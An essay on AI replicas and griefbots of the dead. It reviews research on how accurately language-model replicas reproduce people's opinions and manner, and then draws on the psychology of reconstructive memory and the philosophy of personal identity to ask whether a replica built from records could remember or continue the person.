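Better models haven't solved this problem. The Columbia team used GPT-4.1 for its main results and also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got its best correlation, 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with randomness switched off. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several newer open models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on reasoning problems from the original 500-question survey. The replicas matched their originals with 68 to 72 percent accuracy. But when Zhang and Ma compared people on one question at a time, most correlations were below 0.30, and on about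 half of the tasks the correlations were no better than chance.

A replica can be fairly reliable about matters the person settled long ago, such as their religion or political party, but poor at predicting how they would respond to something new. Bereaved people can often answer questions about those settled matters themselves.

### Five ways in which replicas distort people

Peng and colleagues sorted their replicas' errors into five distortions:

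- Insufficient individuation means that replicas of different people are too alike. Their answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping means that a replica answers like a typical member of the person's social group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full replicas were 0.132 away from the replicas built on demographics and 0.252 away from the actual people.
- Representation bias means that replicas are more accurate for some groups than for others. People with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious habits got the better replicas.
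- Ideological bias means that the replicas lean towards certain views. They trusted other people more than their originals did, and were more comfortable with technology, including algorithms that help employers to hire.
- Hyper-rationality means that the replicas know too much and reason too well. Zhang and Ma found a clear case with a question about the number of African countries. Replicas running on three different models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93 percent of the time, whoever they were supposed to be.

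Park and colleagues tested their own replicas for these distortions and found that using the interview and survey together reduced most of them, but not hyper-rationality. The replicas' answers matched those of the real people slightly more often than they matched a demographic stereotype, by 3.6 percentage points. The replicas had almost no partisan lean, and their accuracy varied by education and income no more than the consistency of those groups' own answers did. The replicas were still too alike. The spread of their answers was 87 percent as wide as the real one, up from 70 percent with demographics alone.

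This last distortion is easy to overlook in a griefbot because it makes the replica more impressive. If a grandfather was bad at geography and never admitted it, his replica may still answer geography questions well, and a grandchild who never met him has no reason to find that odd.

A replica that is accurate on average can also do badly with unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 users, about 870 words each, had them fill in a 60-question personality test as each user, and compared the results with the users' real scores. On openness to experience, which includes curiosity and a taste for art and ideas, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.5 points on a five-point scale. But it was off by about 1.1 points for the quarter of users with the lowest scores, and by about 0.2 for the quarter with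 the highest. GPT-4 tended to portray people as open-minded, and most of these users were. Without any posts to read, two smaller models did slightly better overall than GPT-4, with an error of 0.47.

Across the other traits, the posts helped in some cases but not in others, and the models tended to place people at the extremes closer to the middle. The four models are old. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the newest, Llama 3.1, in 2024. A few hundred words of Facebook posts are also much thinner evidence than an interview, so the study is a poor guide to what a current model could do with a good archive. Its method is still worth copying. Families tend to remember what was unusual about someone, and an average error is weak evidence of whether a replica preserves that.

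### Can people who know the original tell the difference?

An answer such as "somewhat agree" doesn't show a person's manner. Three studies have tested replicas' manner and personal knowledge together by asking people who knew the person to judge what the replica wrote.

Shi and colleagues made replicas of 12 people and recruited 114 judges who knew the person they were judging at least slightly. A judge chatted for three minutes with either the person or a replica, starting from a topic such as a favourite holiday or whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and then decided which it was. The best replica, a small model fine-tuned on the person's messages and connected to a store of their memories, passed as the real person in 44 percent of its chats. The best prompt-based replica passed in 25 percent, and one running on GPT-4o passed in 5 percent.

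The real people passed in 71 percent of chats. In the other 29 percent, judges mistook someone they knew for a machine, probably in part because they had been warned to expect one. The best replica's 44 percent should therefore be compared with 71 percent rather than 100.

Judges were better at spotting the replica if they and the person often texted each other. Closeness alone did not help, and some friends and siblings who seldom texted the person were fooled. A sister who always telephones her brother may know him very well and still have little idea how he types. The most reliable way to expose a replica was to ask about something current, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or about where the person was at that moment. A model that can search the web could now answer questions about current events. Asking where the person is would not help expose a griefbot, because its users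 know that the person is dead.

Connecting the memory store raised the judges' ratings of how human the partner seemed from 3.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale when the topic was personal. Ratings dipped slightly on general topics because the models sometimes brought up remembered details that did not fit the conversation, so even accurate memories can make a replica less like the person.

The *Individual Turing Test* by Guo and colleagues compared acquaintances with strangers as judges of a replica. The volunteer and five versions of his replica each replied to 60 prompts, half of them small talk and half questions about opinions. Seven acquaintances, all friends of his for at least three years, ranked the replies by how likely they were to be his. Five strangers did the same with only a short profile of his education, work and background.

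The acquaintances put his real replies first most often. The strangers instead ranked his replies significantly below those of one replica, an ordinary model that looked up his memories but had not been fine-tuned to imitate his style. The versions without fine-tuning did worst among the acquaintances. The strangers seem to have chosen the reply that best fit the profile, and a real person's replies are often too short, too blunt or too odd to fit a profile.

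The study covers one man, 12 judges and a small model, and the acquaintances read single replies instead of holding a conversation. Even so, the contrast matters for anyone reading a company's claims. A journalist or investor who finds a demonstration uncannily human is judging as a stranger, and so is a grandchild born after the person's death.

In the Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues put a judge in a text chat with two players, the target and an impersonator. First they had ten groups of three friends play without any AI, taking turns in each role. The players had ten minutes to plan something absurd together, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules barred private questions that would have immediately revealed who was who. Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, a score they could have reached by guessing. In interviews afterwards,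 most groups mentioned the same four clues: word choice, typing habits such as emojis and misspellings, how organised the person seemed, and how outgoing they seemed. Values and preferences seldom came up.

The researchers then tested the replica of their lead author with 20 of his friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years. Nobody told the friends that an AI was playing. In ten rounds, the replica competed with a friend imitating the author, and judges took the replica for the real author in seven. In another 20 rounds, the replica competed with the author himself, and judges correctly identified him in 13.

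Neither result is distinguishable from chance. If the judges had tossed coins, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would have turned up about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to seven about a quarter of the time. If judges can pick the author in 65 percent of rounds, the test would have needed about 85 rounds, not 20, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this.

The rounds without AI raise a bigger difficulty. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes scoring such tests by the judge's advantage over guessing:

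advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|

The score is 0 for a judge who is right half the time and 1 for one who is always right. Judges scored 0.30 when telling the author from his replica, but only 0.13 when telling their friends from one another. If people can hardly tell their own friends apart under these rules, their failure to spot a replica is weak evidence that it resembled the author.

The judges' comments are more useful than the score. Of the seven who picked the replica over the author, five said they had relied on writing style. Judges who were not convinced complained more about how the replica behaved than about facts. One said he had called it incompetent and got no reaction, whereas the author would have pushed back. Another thought it was trying to sound like the author instead of taking part in the story. The researchers had instructed the model to stay on topic, which may have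 made it too meek. When asked directly at the end, six of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI.

Software can pick up differences in style that people miss. Forensic linguists use authorship-verification programs, which compare features such as word frequencies and punctuation to estimate whether the same person wrote two texts. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that such programs could still distinguish an author's writing from a model's imitations when the model had only a prompt with a few samples. A prompted replica may therefore reproduce the habits that friends notice, such as a catchphrase, but miss the subtler ones that the programs detect. Fine-tuned replicas might do better against these programs.

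All three studies with human judges used models released in 2024 or earlier. A current model would probably overuse emojis less and follow a conversation better. Replicas' opinions have been tested with a recent frontier model, but the evidence on their manner is two years behind the products on sale.

### Long acquaintance, new situations and the dead

Some of these judges had known the original for more than a decade, but they had only three minutes, ten minutes or a single reply in which to judge the replica. Guo and colleagues left out the volunteer's immediate family. Brunet argues that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse are "different instruments", and that the number of messages in a test and the time they span both matter. Ten thousand messages in a week would show whether a replica contradicts itself, while ten messages spread over six months would show whether it changes as a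 person does when things happen to them. A widow who uses a griefbot every evening for a year is carrying out both tests at once, though nobody is recording the results.

The questionnaire studies don't fill this gap. Park and colleagues gave the model no more than four questions at a time, so they didn't test whether its answers stayed consistent over a long conversation. Their participants answered again after two weeks. That interval can reveal carelessness and indecision, but most people won't divorce, fall ill, lose their faith or become grandparents in that time.

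Some evidence suggests that telling replicas about changed circumstances doesn't help them predict how a particular person would answer. Zhang and Ma tested this using a survey that had followed Americans through the Covid-19 pandemic in repeated waves. They gave the replicas different dates and accounts of current events, and checked whether their predictions improved. Accuracy hardly changed, even though the models usually recognised the date and events they had been given. For Gemma 4, it stayed between 0.784 and 0.788 across the different prompts.

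A stricter experiment would build a replica from what someone had said up to 2015, tell it what happened to them afterwards, and compare its answers with those the person gives now. Long-running surveys, such as the German panel that Kinzinger and Hartmann used, which goes back 41 years, have the material for this. Success would still be hard to define, because a person's reaction to a bereavement or a new job depends partly on luck. Brunet argues that a replica should produce the range of paths a person might have taken, each about as often as they would have taken it, and need not predict the one they actually took. A climate model similarly gives the usual range of July temperatures, not the weather on a given day. But each person lives through only one of those paths, so researchers could check the range across thousands of people and still not know whether it was right for any one of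 them.

A dead person can't give new answers to compare with the replica's. A family could build a replica from some of a man's letters and check how well it reproduces the rest. This would test how closely the replica matches the way he wrote to those people in those years, but not whether it can predict what he would have said to a granddaughter born after he died, or about an illness he never knew his wife had.

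Someone who makes a replica of themselves can test it while they are alive by answering a few hundred new questions and comparing the replica's answers with their own. They can answer the same questions again a fortnight later to see how consistent their own answers are. The family would then know how often this replica was wrong and on which subjects it did worst. Those results would apply only to the replica as it was on the day of the test, and to the kinds of question the person thought to include. If a question first comes up after the death, relatives can say whether the replica's answer sounds like the person, but they can't find out whether the person would have given it.

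## Does an archive hold a person's memories?

Ten years of messages amount to only a few months of a person's talk. Recording more might seem enough to give a replica the person's memories. Gordon Bell, an American computer engineer, recorded far more than most people ever will.

### The fullest archive

Bell began scanning his papers in 1998 and then saved almost everything that passed through his computer, a practice now known as lifelogging. By November 2005, as Gemmell, Bell and Lueder (2006) report in *MyLifeBits*, his archive had 245,371 items, including 97,271 emails, 70,918 web pages and 43,812 pictures. Software the three men wrote at Microsoft captured his phone calls and logged his keystrokes. He also wore a SenseCam, a small camera that hung around his neck and took a picture whenever the light changed or it sensed a nearby person's body heat. The whole archive took up 107.6 gigabytes,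 which would now fit on a phone.

Bell said in Business Insider's *This Microsoft legend has a mind-blowing theory* that "what's on your computer, the lifelog, is really your personal memory". His colleague Jim Gemmell, in a Microsoft (2009) feature about their book *Total Recall*, called forgetting "a bug in human memory, not a feature". In *Digital Immortality* (2001), Bell and Gray predicted that avatars able to answer questions would gradually become indistinguishable from the people they represented.

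In practice, Bell had trouble retrieving anything from the archive. Gemmell described the early version as "a black hole" in *Remember This?*, a 2007 profile in *The New Yorker*. In one scene, Bell is watching his screen saver show old photographs at random when a picture of a boy appears. "That just looks like a kid," he says, and he can't remember which one. The archive had kept the photograph, but nobody had recorded the boy's name.

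The SenseCam had a similar gap. It photographed things Bell hadn't noticed because he was thinking about something else, but it couldn't capture his thoughts. He could have spoken them into a recorder, but he typically recorded only conversations.

The screen saver was one of the most useful parts of the system. Gemmell and colleagues admit that Bell would never search for most of his items, and that people almost never watched the videos until the screen saver began showing clips. In a family room, the pictures started conversations, which the researchers wanted to record too. The pictures prompted the people in the room to do the remembering.

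An heir would have a harder time. At a thousand SenseCam pictures a day and two seconds per picture, looking through one year would take about 200 hours. Bell and Gray had wondered, "Will it take a lifetime to see another's lifetime?" Bell had given up the camera by 2016. CIO's *Lifelogging is dead (for now)* (2016) quotes him as saying that the project "wasn't something that was bringing a lot of value to my life", though he expected artificial intelligence to make lifelogs more useful. A language model can now search such a collection quickly, which removes much of the difficulty of looking through it. It would find the photograph of the boy, but it could supply a name only if someone had written it down.

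When the Morgan Library in New York invited Bell to speak at an exhibition of diaries, he asked himself how MyLifeBits differed from a diary. He suggested that the difference might be "the explicit act of reflection". Psychologists have found that people do something like this whenever they remember, even if they believe they are just replaying what happened.

### How people rebuild the past

During the First World War, the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett had students read a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts" and write it out from memory, first after about 15 minutes and then at longer and longer intervals. Liu (2010) reports that there were 20 students and that Bartlett wanted a story from a very different culture, with events that had no obvious logical order.

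In the story, two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in canoes ask them to join a raid. One goes. During the fighting he hears that he has been hit, feels no pain, and decides that his companions are ghosts. He returns home and tells people what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces one student's version, written after 20 hours. In this version, the men are fishing, one refuses to join the party "on the ground of family ties", and the ghosts are the enemy. The student kept the black thing but turned much of the rest into an English adventure story.

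Bartlett called remembering "an imaginative reconstruction". He published sample retellings of a story rather than totals, and for decades other psychologists failed to replicate his results. Bergman and Roediger succeeded in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999), testing people after 15 minutes, one week and six months. As time passed, participants forgot more and distorted a growing share of what they still wrote. After long delays, they also added things that were never in the story.

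However, memory can be reconstructive and still be accurate. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that textbooks, and sometimes Bartlett himself, exaggerated his findings. Bartlett's own book describes a woman who still recalled two proper names from the story ten years later. People may also remember more than they tell on one occasion. Wheeler and Roediger found in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* that people who recalled material, including this same story, several times at short intervals tended to do better on later attempts. An interviewer who records one telling of an event will probably miss details that the speaker would have added an hour later.

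Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch tested memories in which people had a more personal stake than Bartlett's students had in the story. They studied how people remembered hearing that the space shuttle *Challenger* had exploded in January 1986. The morning after, first-year students at Emory University in Atlanta wrote down where they had been, what they were doing and who told them. About two and a half years later, 44 of them answered the same questions. Neisser and Harsch scored how well the two accounts matched, from 0 to 7. The average score was about 3, and a quarter of the students scored 0, but the whole group's average confidence was 4.17 out of 5.

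*Phantom flashbulbs*, the chapter Neisser and Harsch published on the experiment in 1992, opens with two accounts by one student. The day after the Challenger explosion, she wrote that she was in her religion class when some people walked in talking about it. In her later account, she was in her dorm room watching television with her roommate when a news flash came on. According to The New Yorker's *You Have No Idea What Happened*, she was absolutely certain of the later version. When Neisser and Harsch showed students what they had written in 1986, none of those who had misremembered claimed that the original memory had come back, even though they had an accurate record in their own handwriting.

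Neisser had made a similar mistake himself. For years he remembered listening to a baseball game on the radio when an announcer broke in with news of Pearl Harbor. The MIT Press Reader's *What Are Flashbulb Memories?* recounts how he eventually realised that nobody broadcasts baseball in December. Other psychologists later pointed out that the radio had carried a football game that day between the Giants and the Dodgers, team names he would have known from baseball. If that was the game he heard, he remembered the radio and the interruption correctly but reconstructed the sport from the team names.

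Other people's words can also become part of a memory. In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed 195 students slides of a red Datsun that stopped at a junction and then hit a pedestrian. Half the students saw a stop sign and half saw a yield sign. Afterwards they answered a question that mentioned either the sign they had seen or the other one. When they then had to pick the slide they had seen, 75 percent of those asked about the correct sign chose correctly, but only 41 percent of those asked about the wrong sign did.

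Loftus thought the false detail could replace the true one. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that some students might never have noticed the sign and just believed what the question implied. In their own version of the experiment, people chose between the original item and a new one, and those who had been misled did about as well as those who hadn't. Misinformation can therefore change what people report without erasing the original memory.

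Experiments on animals suggest that recall can sometimes alter the stored memory too. In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. Later they played the tone again and injected the rats' amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, with a drug that stops cells from making proteins. These rats showed much less fear of the tone afterward. Rats that got the drug without hearing the tone again stayed afraid. Recall seemed to have made the memory unstable for a while, so that the brain had to store it again, a process researchers call reconsolidation. This doesn't happen with every memory. According to *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories*, strong memories, and those that are weeks or months old, often resist disruption. A man's memory of his wedding day can change in ways that a video of it cannot, though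 the evidence falls far short of showing that he rewrites the memory each time he describes it.

### Why people don't simply replay

The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis have argued that a memory made of separable pieces is useful because people also need to imagine the future. Someone preparing for an argument with her brother needs to combine his temper, his kitchen and a subject they have never discussed. A recording of their previous arguments wouldn't contain that combination. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, report that a large body of research supports the view that one cognitive system handles both remembering and imagining the future. On this account, memory errors are a side effect of the ability to recombine pieces of memory.

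Martin Conway, a British psychologist, linked the rebuilding of memories to a person's sense of self. He thought that people assemble a memory from knowledge at several levels, from whole periods of life ("when the children were small") down to fragments of sight and sound, and that their current goals influence what they retrieve. They need the result to fit what happened, but also to fit who they now think they are. If Conway is right, a sixty-year-old's memory of an event at twenty also contains information about who they are at sixty, which a diary written at twenty can't contain.

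### One day in four versions

Imagine that in August 1984 a woman called Margaret wrote in her diary: "Arran with Jean. Ferry late, rain by noon. J left the sandwiches on the bus. Home 8.30, soaked." On the island Jean, Margaret's sister, had said she wanted to leave her husband, and Margaret had told her not to be silly. Margaret didn't write this down because Jean had asked her to keep it to herself.

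Margaret told a friend about her day trip with Jean five years later, when Jean had divorced, and again thirty years later, when Jean was dead. After Margaret died, Jean's daughter asked a replica of her about the trip, and it replied, "Your mum left our sandwiches on the bus! The ferry was late and it poured from noon. We laughed about it all the way home."

| | Diary | Margaret after 5 years | Margaret after 30 years | Replica |
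|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | Late | Forgotten | Forgotten | Late |
| Weather | Rain by noon | Rain | Sunny until they left | Rain from noon |
| Sandwiches | Left on the bus | Left on the bus | Left on the ferry, as on another trip | Left on the bus |
| Jean's marriage | Nothing | Almost word for word | The gist, and a belief that Jean was frightened | Nothing |
| Journey home | Arrived at 8.30, soaked | Hardly spoke | Hardly spoke, and Margaret blames herself | Laughter |

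The replica is more accurate about the ferry, the weather and the sandwiches than Margaret was at the end of her life. Its account of the journey home is wrong because the diary barely mentions that journey and the laughter in the account came from the base model.

In 1984 and 1989, it had not occurred to Margaret that Jean was frightened. The idea may be mistaken, and Jean can no longer confirm it, but Margaret reached it by rethinking something she had heard, with thirty more years of experience.

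### What makes a thought a memory

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the classic philosophical answer in 1966. As Michaelian and Robins set it out, a person remembers an event if and only if:

1. the person now represents the event, for example by picturing it or describing it;
2. the person experienced the event when it happened;
3. the experience caused the present representation, through a memory trace that it left in the person.

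The trace requirement is meant to exclude cases like that of Roger, an invented character. Roger goes to a magic show and tells his friend Lane about it, then loses all memory of his past in an accident. Lane tells him about the show, and Roger can describe it again. His experience caused his present description, because without it Lane would have had nothing to pass on. Most people would still say that Roger has learned about the show a second time and doesn't remember it. The causal chain ran through Lane's words, and nothing the show left in Roger played any part.

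Margaret's diary plays the same role for the replica as Lane does for Roger. Her day on Arran caused her to write the entry, and the entry caused the replica's answer. But the replica was never on Arran, so it doesn't meet the second condition. It has only a description of the day. The replica is even further from remembering than Roger, because he saw the show.

The same diary could have prompted Margaret to remember. Martin and Deutscher allow for even a great deal of prompting, as long as a trace inside the person is also active. If Margaret had read the line about the sandwiches in 1989 and suddenly heard Jean's voice on the beach, she would have been remembering. The replica has the same line but no trace for it to prompt.

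A defender of archives could reply that a trace need not be inside anyone's skull. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook and consults it automatically. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people. Bell hoped to use MyLifeBits in roughly this way. But the argument depends on a living person who wrote the notes, trusts them and uses them to guide what he does. When Otto dies, his notebook is no longer part of anyone's mind in that way, though his family can still read it.

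Reconstruction is a problem for the causal theory because it can make it hard to say which experience caused a memory. Several trips may contribute to a single trace, and several traces to a single recollection, as happened with Margaret's sandwiches. Some philosophers have revised the theory to allow a memory to include new material, as long as some of its content comes from the original experience. In *Propping up the Causal Theory*, Langland-Hassan defends the requirement of a trace against the objection that traces blend many experiences.

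Kourken Michaelian abandons the requirement. On his simulation theory, remembering an event means imagining it with a system that reliably produces mostly accurate representations of one's past. Such a system draws on information from many experiences, and none of the content of a memory may come from the experience of the remembered event. The reliability of the process distinguishes memory from confabulation, in which people sincerely describe events that never happened.

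This looks much more favorable to the replica, which also assembles a plausible past from many sources. Reliability is one obstacle. A replica that kept closely to the diary might be reliable enough, but one that answered whatever a niece asked would often have to guess, as the replicas built from two-hour interviews did.

Better engineering could reduce the guessing, but it wouldn't settle whose past the replica is imagining. Michaelian's theory concerns people who imagine events from their own past. The day on Arran is part of the replica's own past only if the replica is Margaret, so using its "memories" to prove that it is her assumes the conclusion. Philosophers have defined a looser notion, quasi-memory, partly to avoid this circularity.

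Neither theory therefore currently supports the claim that the replica remembers Arran. The causal theory rules this out because of where the replica's information came from, and the simulation theory leaves the question open until someone shows on other grounds that the replica and Margaret are the same person.

### "Human memory is reconstruction too"

Supporters of replicas could still use the psychology to argue that if Margaret was also piecing together a story from fragments, the replica's version is as good as hers.

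An archive may be more reliable than a person's memory for checkable facts. The Emory students' questionnaires were far more reliable about the morning of the explosion than their confident recollections. Strong feeling doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Science and the Kennedy Assassination* describes research in which Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin found that students' memories of hearing about the attacks of 11 September 2001 were no more accurate than their memories of everyday events, though the students firmly believed in them. A niece who wants to know when the rain started should trust the diary over her aunt's memory. But that accuracy comes from the diary, and she would do better still to read it herself.

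The argument fails where the record has gaps. Margaret filled the gaps in her memory from her own life. The sandwiches she placed on the ferry came from another trip with Jean, and she believed Jean was frightened because she had known her for sixty years, so even her mistakes are evidence about her. The replica filled its gap with what many strangers have written about days out. The niece can learn nothing about her mother or her aunt from its mistake about the laughter, though she may well come to remember it as something she knows about them.

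Fine-tuning makes the comparison with memory closer, but only up to a point. The philosopher John Sutton describes human memories as "blended, not laid down independently once and for all", which could also describe what training does to a person's messages. But the day on Arran affected Margaret through the cold, the smell of the bus and Jean's expression, most of which she could never have put into words, while only the 20 or so words she wrote that evening could affect the model's weights.

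A replica's account may also be several steps further from the event. *Bartlett revisited* compares one person recalling a word list several times with a list passed from person to person. Individuals recalled about as many of the original words each time. When the list was passed along, people lost original words at every step, but the number of related words that had never been on the list stayed steady, so false items made up a growing share of the total. A replica that works from a summary of an interview transcript is at the end of a similar chain. Builders can shorten the chain by having the model retrieve the original entry every time, but they have no access to the event beyond what the entry records.

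The largest loss comes earlier, when a memory is never recorded. Margaret remembered the conversation about Jean's marriage best, but out of loyalty she wrote nothing about it. Bell's camera would have photographed Jean's face on the beach, and a microphone might have captured every word she spoke. Neither would have recorded that Margaret answered sharply because she was jealous, or that she knew it by the time they reached the ferry.

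### Memory in the brain

If Martin and Deutscher are right about traces, Margaret's memories would have been in her brain. Neuroscientists call such a trace an engram, and they have good evidence that long-term memories depend on lasting physical structure. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation until the brain's electrical activity ceases. Patients wake with their long-term memories and personality largely intact, as *Structural brain preservation* points out, so something other than electrical activity must hold the information.

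Neuroscientists do not fully agree on how the brain stores memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strong the connections are. Respondents disagreed about how much detail someone would have to measure to read a memory, with answers ranging from parts of cells to individual molecules.

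The researchers also asked about brain preservation, which attempts to keep the brain's structure itself. In the method they described, technicians fix the brain with chemicals and then store it at very low temperature. The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that a brain preserved perfectly this way would retain enough information to decode, in theory, at least some long-term memories. Few respondents gave an answer near 41 percent. Answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, which suggests two camps.

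The respondents may not represent their field. Only 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the other neuroscientists the researchers contacted replied. One of the three researchers also works for a foundation concerned with preserving people after death. The question left out the damage a real brain suffers when its blood supply stops before anyone can preserve it.

The one direct demonstration in an animal that memory can survive freezing comes from nematode worms. Researchers trained the worms, froze them and revived them, and the worms still behaved as they had learned to. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that nobody has independently replicated the result, and that this worm has about 300 neurons while a human has roughly 86 billion. It is unresolved whether preserved structure would be enough to keep a person's memories.

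A preserved brain may still contain the traces that Margaret's day on Arran left, including the conversation on the beach, but nobody knows how to read them. Her diary is readable, but it contains only what she chose to write. Bell's archive was far larger and even included a count of his heartbeats, but it held no information about the connections between his neurons. A language model that processed every item in it could learn a great deal about what Bell did, but would still have to guess who the boy in the photograph was.

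## Does a replica continue the person if identity is psychological continuity?

A language model trained on a man's messages contains no part of his brain, but that need not matter on theories that say psychological continuity, meaning links between mental states, makes someone the same person from year to year. Something other than the original brain might carry those links. Declan Humphreys, of the University of the Sunshine Coast, argued in the conference talk *AI Replicas of the Dead* that if psychological continuity is what matters for survival, the companies selling griefbots are "creating real continuous versions of ourselves" (Humphreys, 2024). His conclusion follows only if a replica is psychologically continuous with the original person, and philosophers have defined that relation precisely enough for us to check.

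### Locke's memory theory and its repairs

The theory starts with John Locke, who distinguished the human being from the person in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. A human being is one living body whose matter gradually changes. A person is a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places, and a person's identity reaches as far back as their consciousness of past actions. If the mayor of Queenborough shared Socrates' consciousness, the two would be the same person. Locke allowed that one consciousness could pass from one substance to another, so he would not have objected to a replica merely because it ran on silicon.

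Taken literally, this means that nobody can forget anything they did. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Locke's account of our personal identity*, derived a contradiction from it. He imagined one life at three points:

1. A boy is beaten for robbing an orchard.
2. As a young officer he captures an enemy standard, and he still remembers the beating.
3. As an old general he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the beating.

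Locke's rule implies that the officer is the same person as the boy and the general is the same person as the officer, but the general is not the same person as the boy. This is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A must be C.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), repaired the theory with overlapping chains of memory. The general is the same person as the boy, even if he has forgotten the beating, if he remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy, or if on each day of his life he remembered some of the day before. Parfit also added links other than memory, such as an intention that someone later carries out, or a belief, desire or trait that persists.

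An older objection applies even to longer chains of memory. Joseph Butler, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), wrote that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". A man born in 1950 may vividly seem to remember commanding at Waterloo, but he doesn't remember it, because he wasn't there. To tell real memories from delusions, we apparently need to know already whether the person who seems to remember an event is the person who experienced it. Defining identity in terms of memory would then be circular.

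Sydney Shoemaker, in *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970), answered with the notion of quasi-memory. In Parfit's version, I have an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if:

1. I seem to remember having the experience;
2. someone had it;
3. my apparent memory depends causally, in the right kind of way, on that experience.

The second condition uses "someone" instead of "I", which removes the circularity. Ordinary memories are then quasi-memories of one's own experiences. Parfit illustrates quasi-memories of another person's experiences with Jane, whose surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. She has never been to Italy, but she seems to remember lightning striking a bell-tower in Venice. Paul remembers it too, and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane can conclude that she knows how the flash looked to Paul.

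### What Parfit's definitions require

Parfit calls the holding of direct links *psychological connectedness*, which comes in degrees. A person on one day and a person on another are *strongly connected* if there are at least half as many direct links between them as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual person's life. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

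Suppose, using invented figures, that *n* is 4,000. A woman of sixty might have only 300 direct links to herself at forty, far below the threshold of 2,000. But if each of the roughly 7,300 days in between has at least 2,000 links to the next, she is psychologically continuous with her younger self. On what Parfit calls the Psychological Criterion, she is then the same person if the continuity has the right kind of cause and no different person is also continuous with the woman of forty.

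Parfit distinguishes three views of what counts as the right cause of psychological continuity, and he tests them with a thought experiment. In the extract printed as *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, he imagines pressing a button on Earth. A scanner destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds an exact copy from new matter. The copy wakes up believing he is Parfit, with that morning's shaving cut still on his lip.

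| Version | The cause must be | The man who wakes on Mars | A replica built from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | the normal one, which includes the continued existence of the brain | is not Parfit | is not the original |
| Wide | reliable | is Parfit | may qualify if records and model transmit the original's states reliably |
| Widest | anything at all | is Parfit | may qualify if enough of its states come from the original |

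Parfit prefers the two wide versions and defends them with the analogy of an artificial eye that sends the optic nerve the same signals as a natural one. Some people might refuse to call the result "seeing", but it would be just as good, because the wearer's visual experiences would still depend on what was in front of them. A replica built from records is more like an eye that transmits a few points of light and fills in the rest of the street from photographs of other streets, so the view could be convincing but wrong about what is actually there.

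### Testing one replica link by link

One test case is the man, here called Alan, who wrote to his brother in 2016 that Leeds was too big for him. In this example, he also gave a two-hour interview in the last year of his life, and a company has fine-tuned a model on his messages and enabled it to retrieve text from the messages and the interview transcript. For each kind of psychological link, the questions are whether the replica has the state and whether it has it because Alan did.

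Shoemaker offers a way to check whether memory claims are causally connected to a person's life. He imagines surgeons moving Brown's brain into Robinson's body. The man who wakes, Brownson, makes memory claims that fit Brown's life. That fit alone is far from sufficient evidence that he is Brown, but Brownson's apparent memories also depend causally on Brown's history. If that history had been different, the apparent memories would have been different in the same way.

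The replica's answer depends on Alan's state of mind only if his state of mind affected the records and the records affect the answer. A builder can test whether the records affect the answer by deleting or rewriting a message and asking the question again. Nobody can rerun Alan's life to test whether his state of mind affected the records, so we have to judge whether he would have written something different if he had thought differently.

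**Memories.** In the interview Alan described arriving in Leeds by train on a wet Sunday, and the replica gives a good account of it. If he had come by bus, he would have said so, and the replica would now talk about a bus. The account therefore passes the counterfactual test, but a page in a careful biography would too. Shoemaker doesn't count knowledge inferred from diaries or photographs as quasi-memory, or knowledge of events that someone forgot and then learned about again, like Roger's magic show.

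In a similar case from Parfit, a climber is knocked unconscious, and his companion, who shouted something just before the fall, later tells him what it was. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. On the Narrow version this isn't a memory, because it comes from the companion's report and the climber's brain never stored the shout. A defender of the replica could reply that the Widest version allows any cause, including a report. But the climber does seem to remember the shout, while Alan's replica produces the sentence "I remember the rain on the carriage window", and whether it seems to the language model that it remembers the rain depends on whether the model is conscious.

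Even a conscious replica would get much less from the transcript than Jane got from Paul's memory traces, which let her learn from the inside part of what it was like to be him that day. Some philosophers doubt that even she could receive all of this. *Further thoughts on memory* discusses Marya Schechtman's objection that a memory gets some of its content from the rest of the person's mind, so some of that content is lost when the memory is transferred to someone else. The paper replies that content depends on a person's relations to their physical and social surroundings. That may answer the objection in Jane's case, but it is little help for a replica that has never been in a physical place such as a railway platform.

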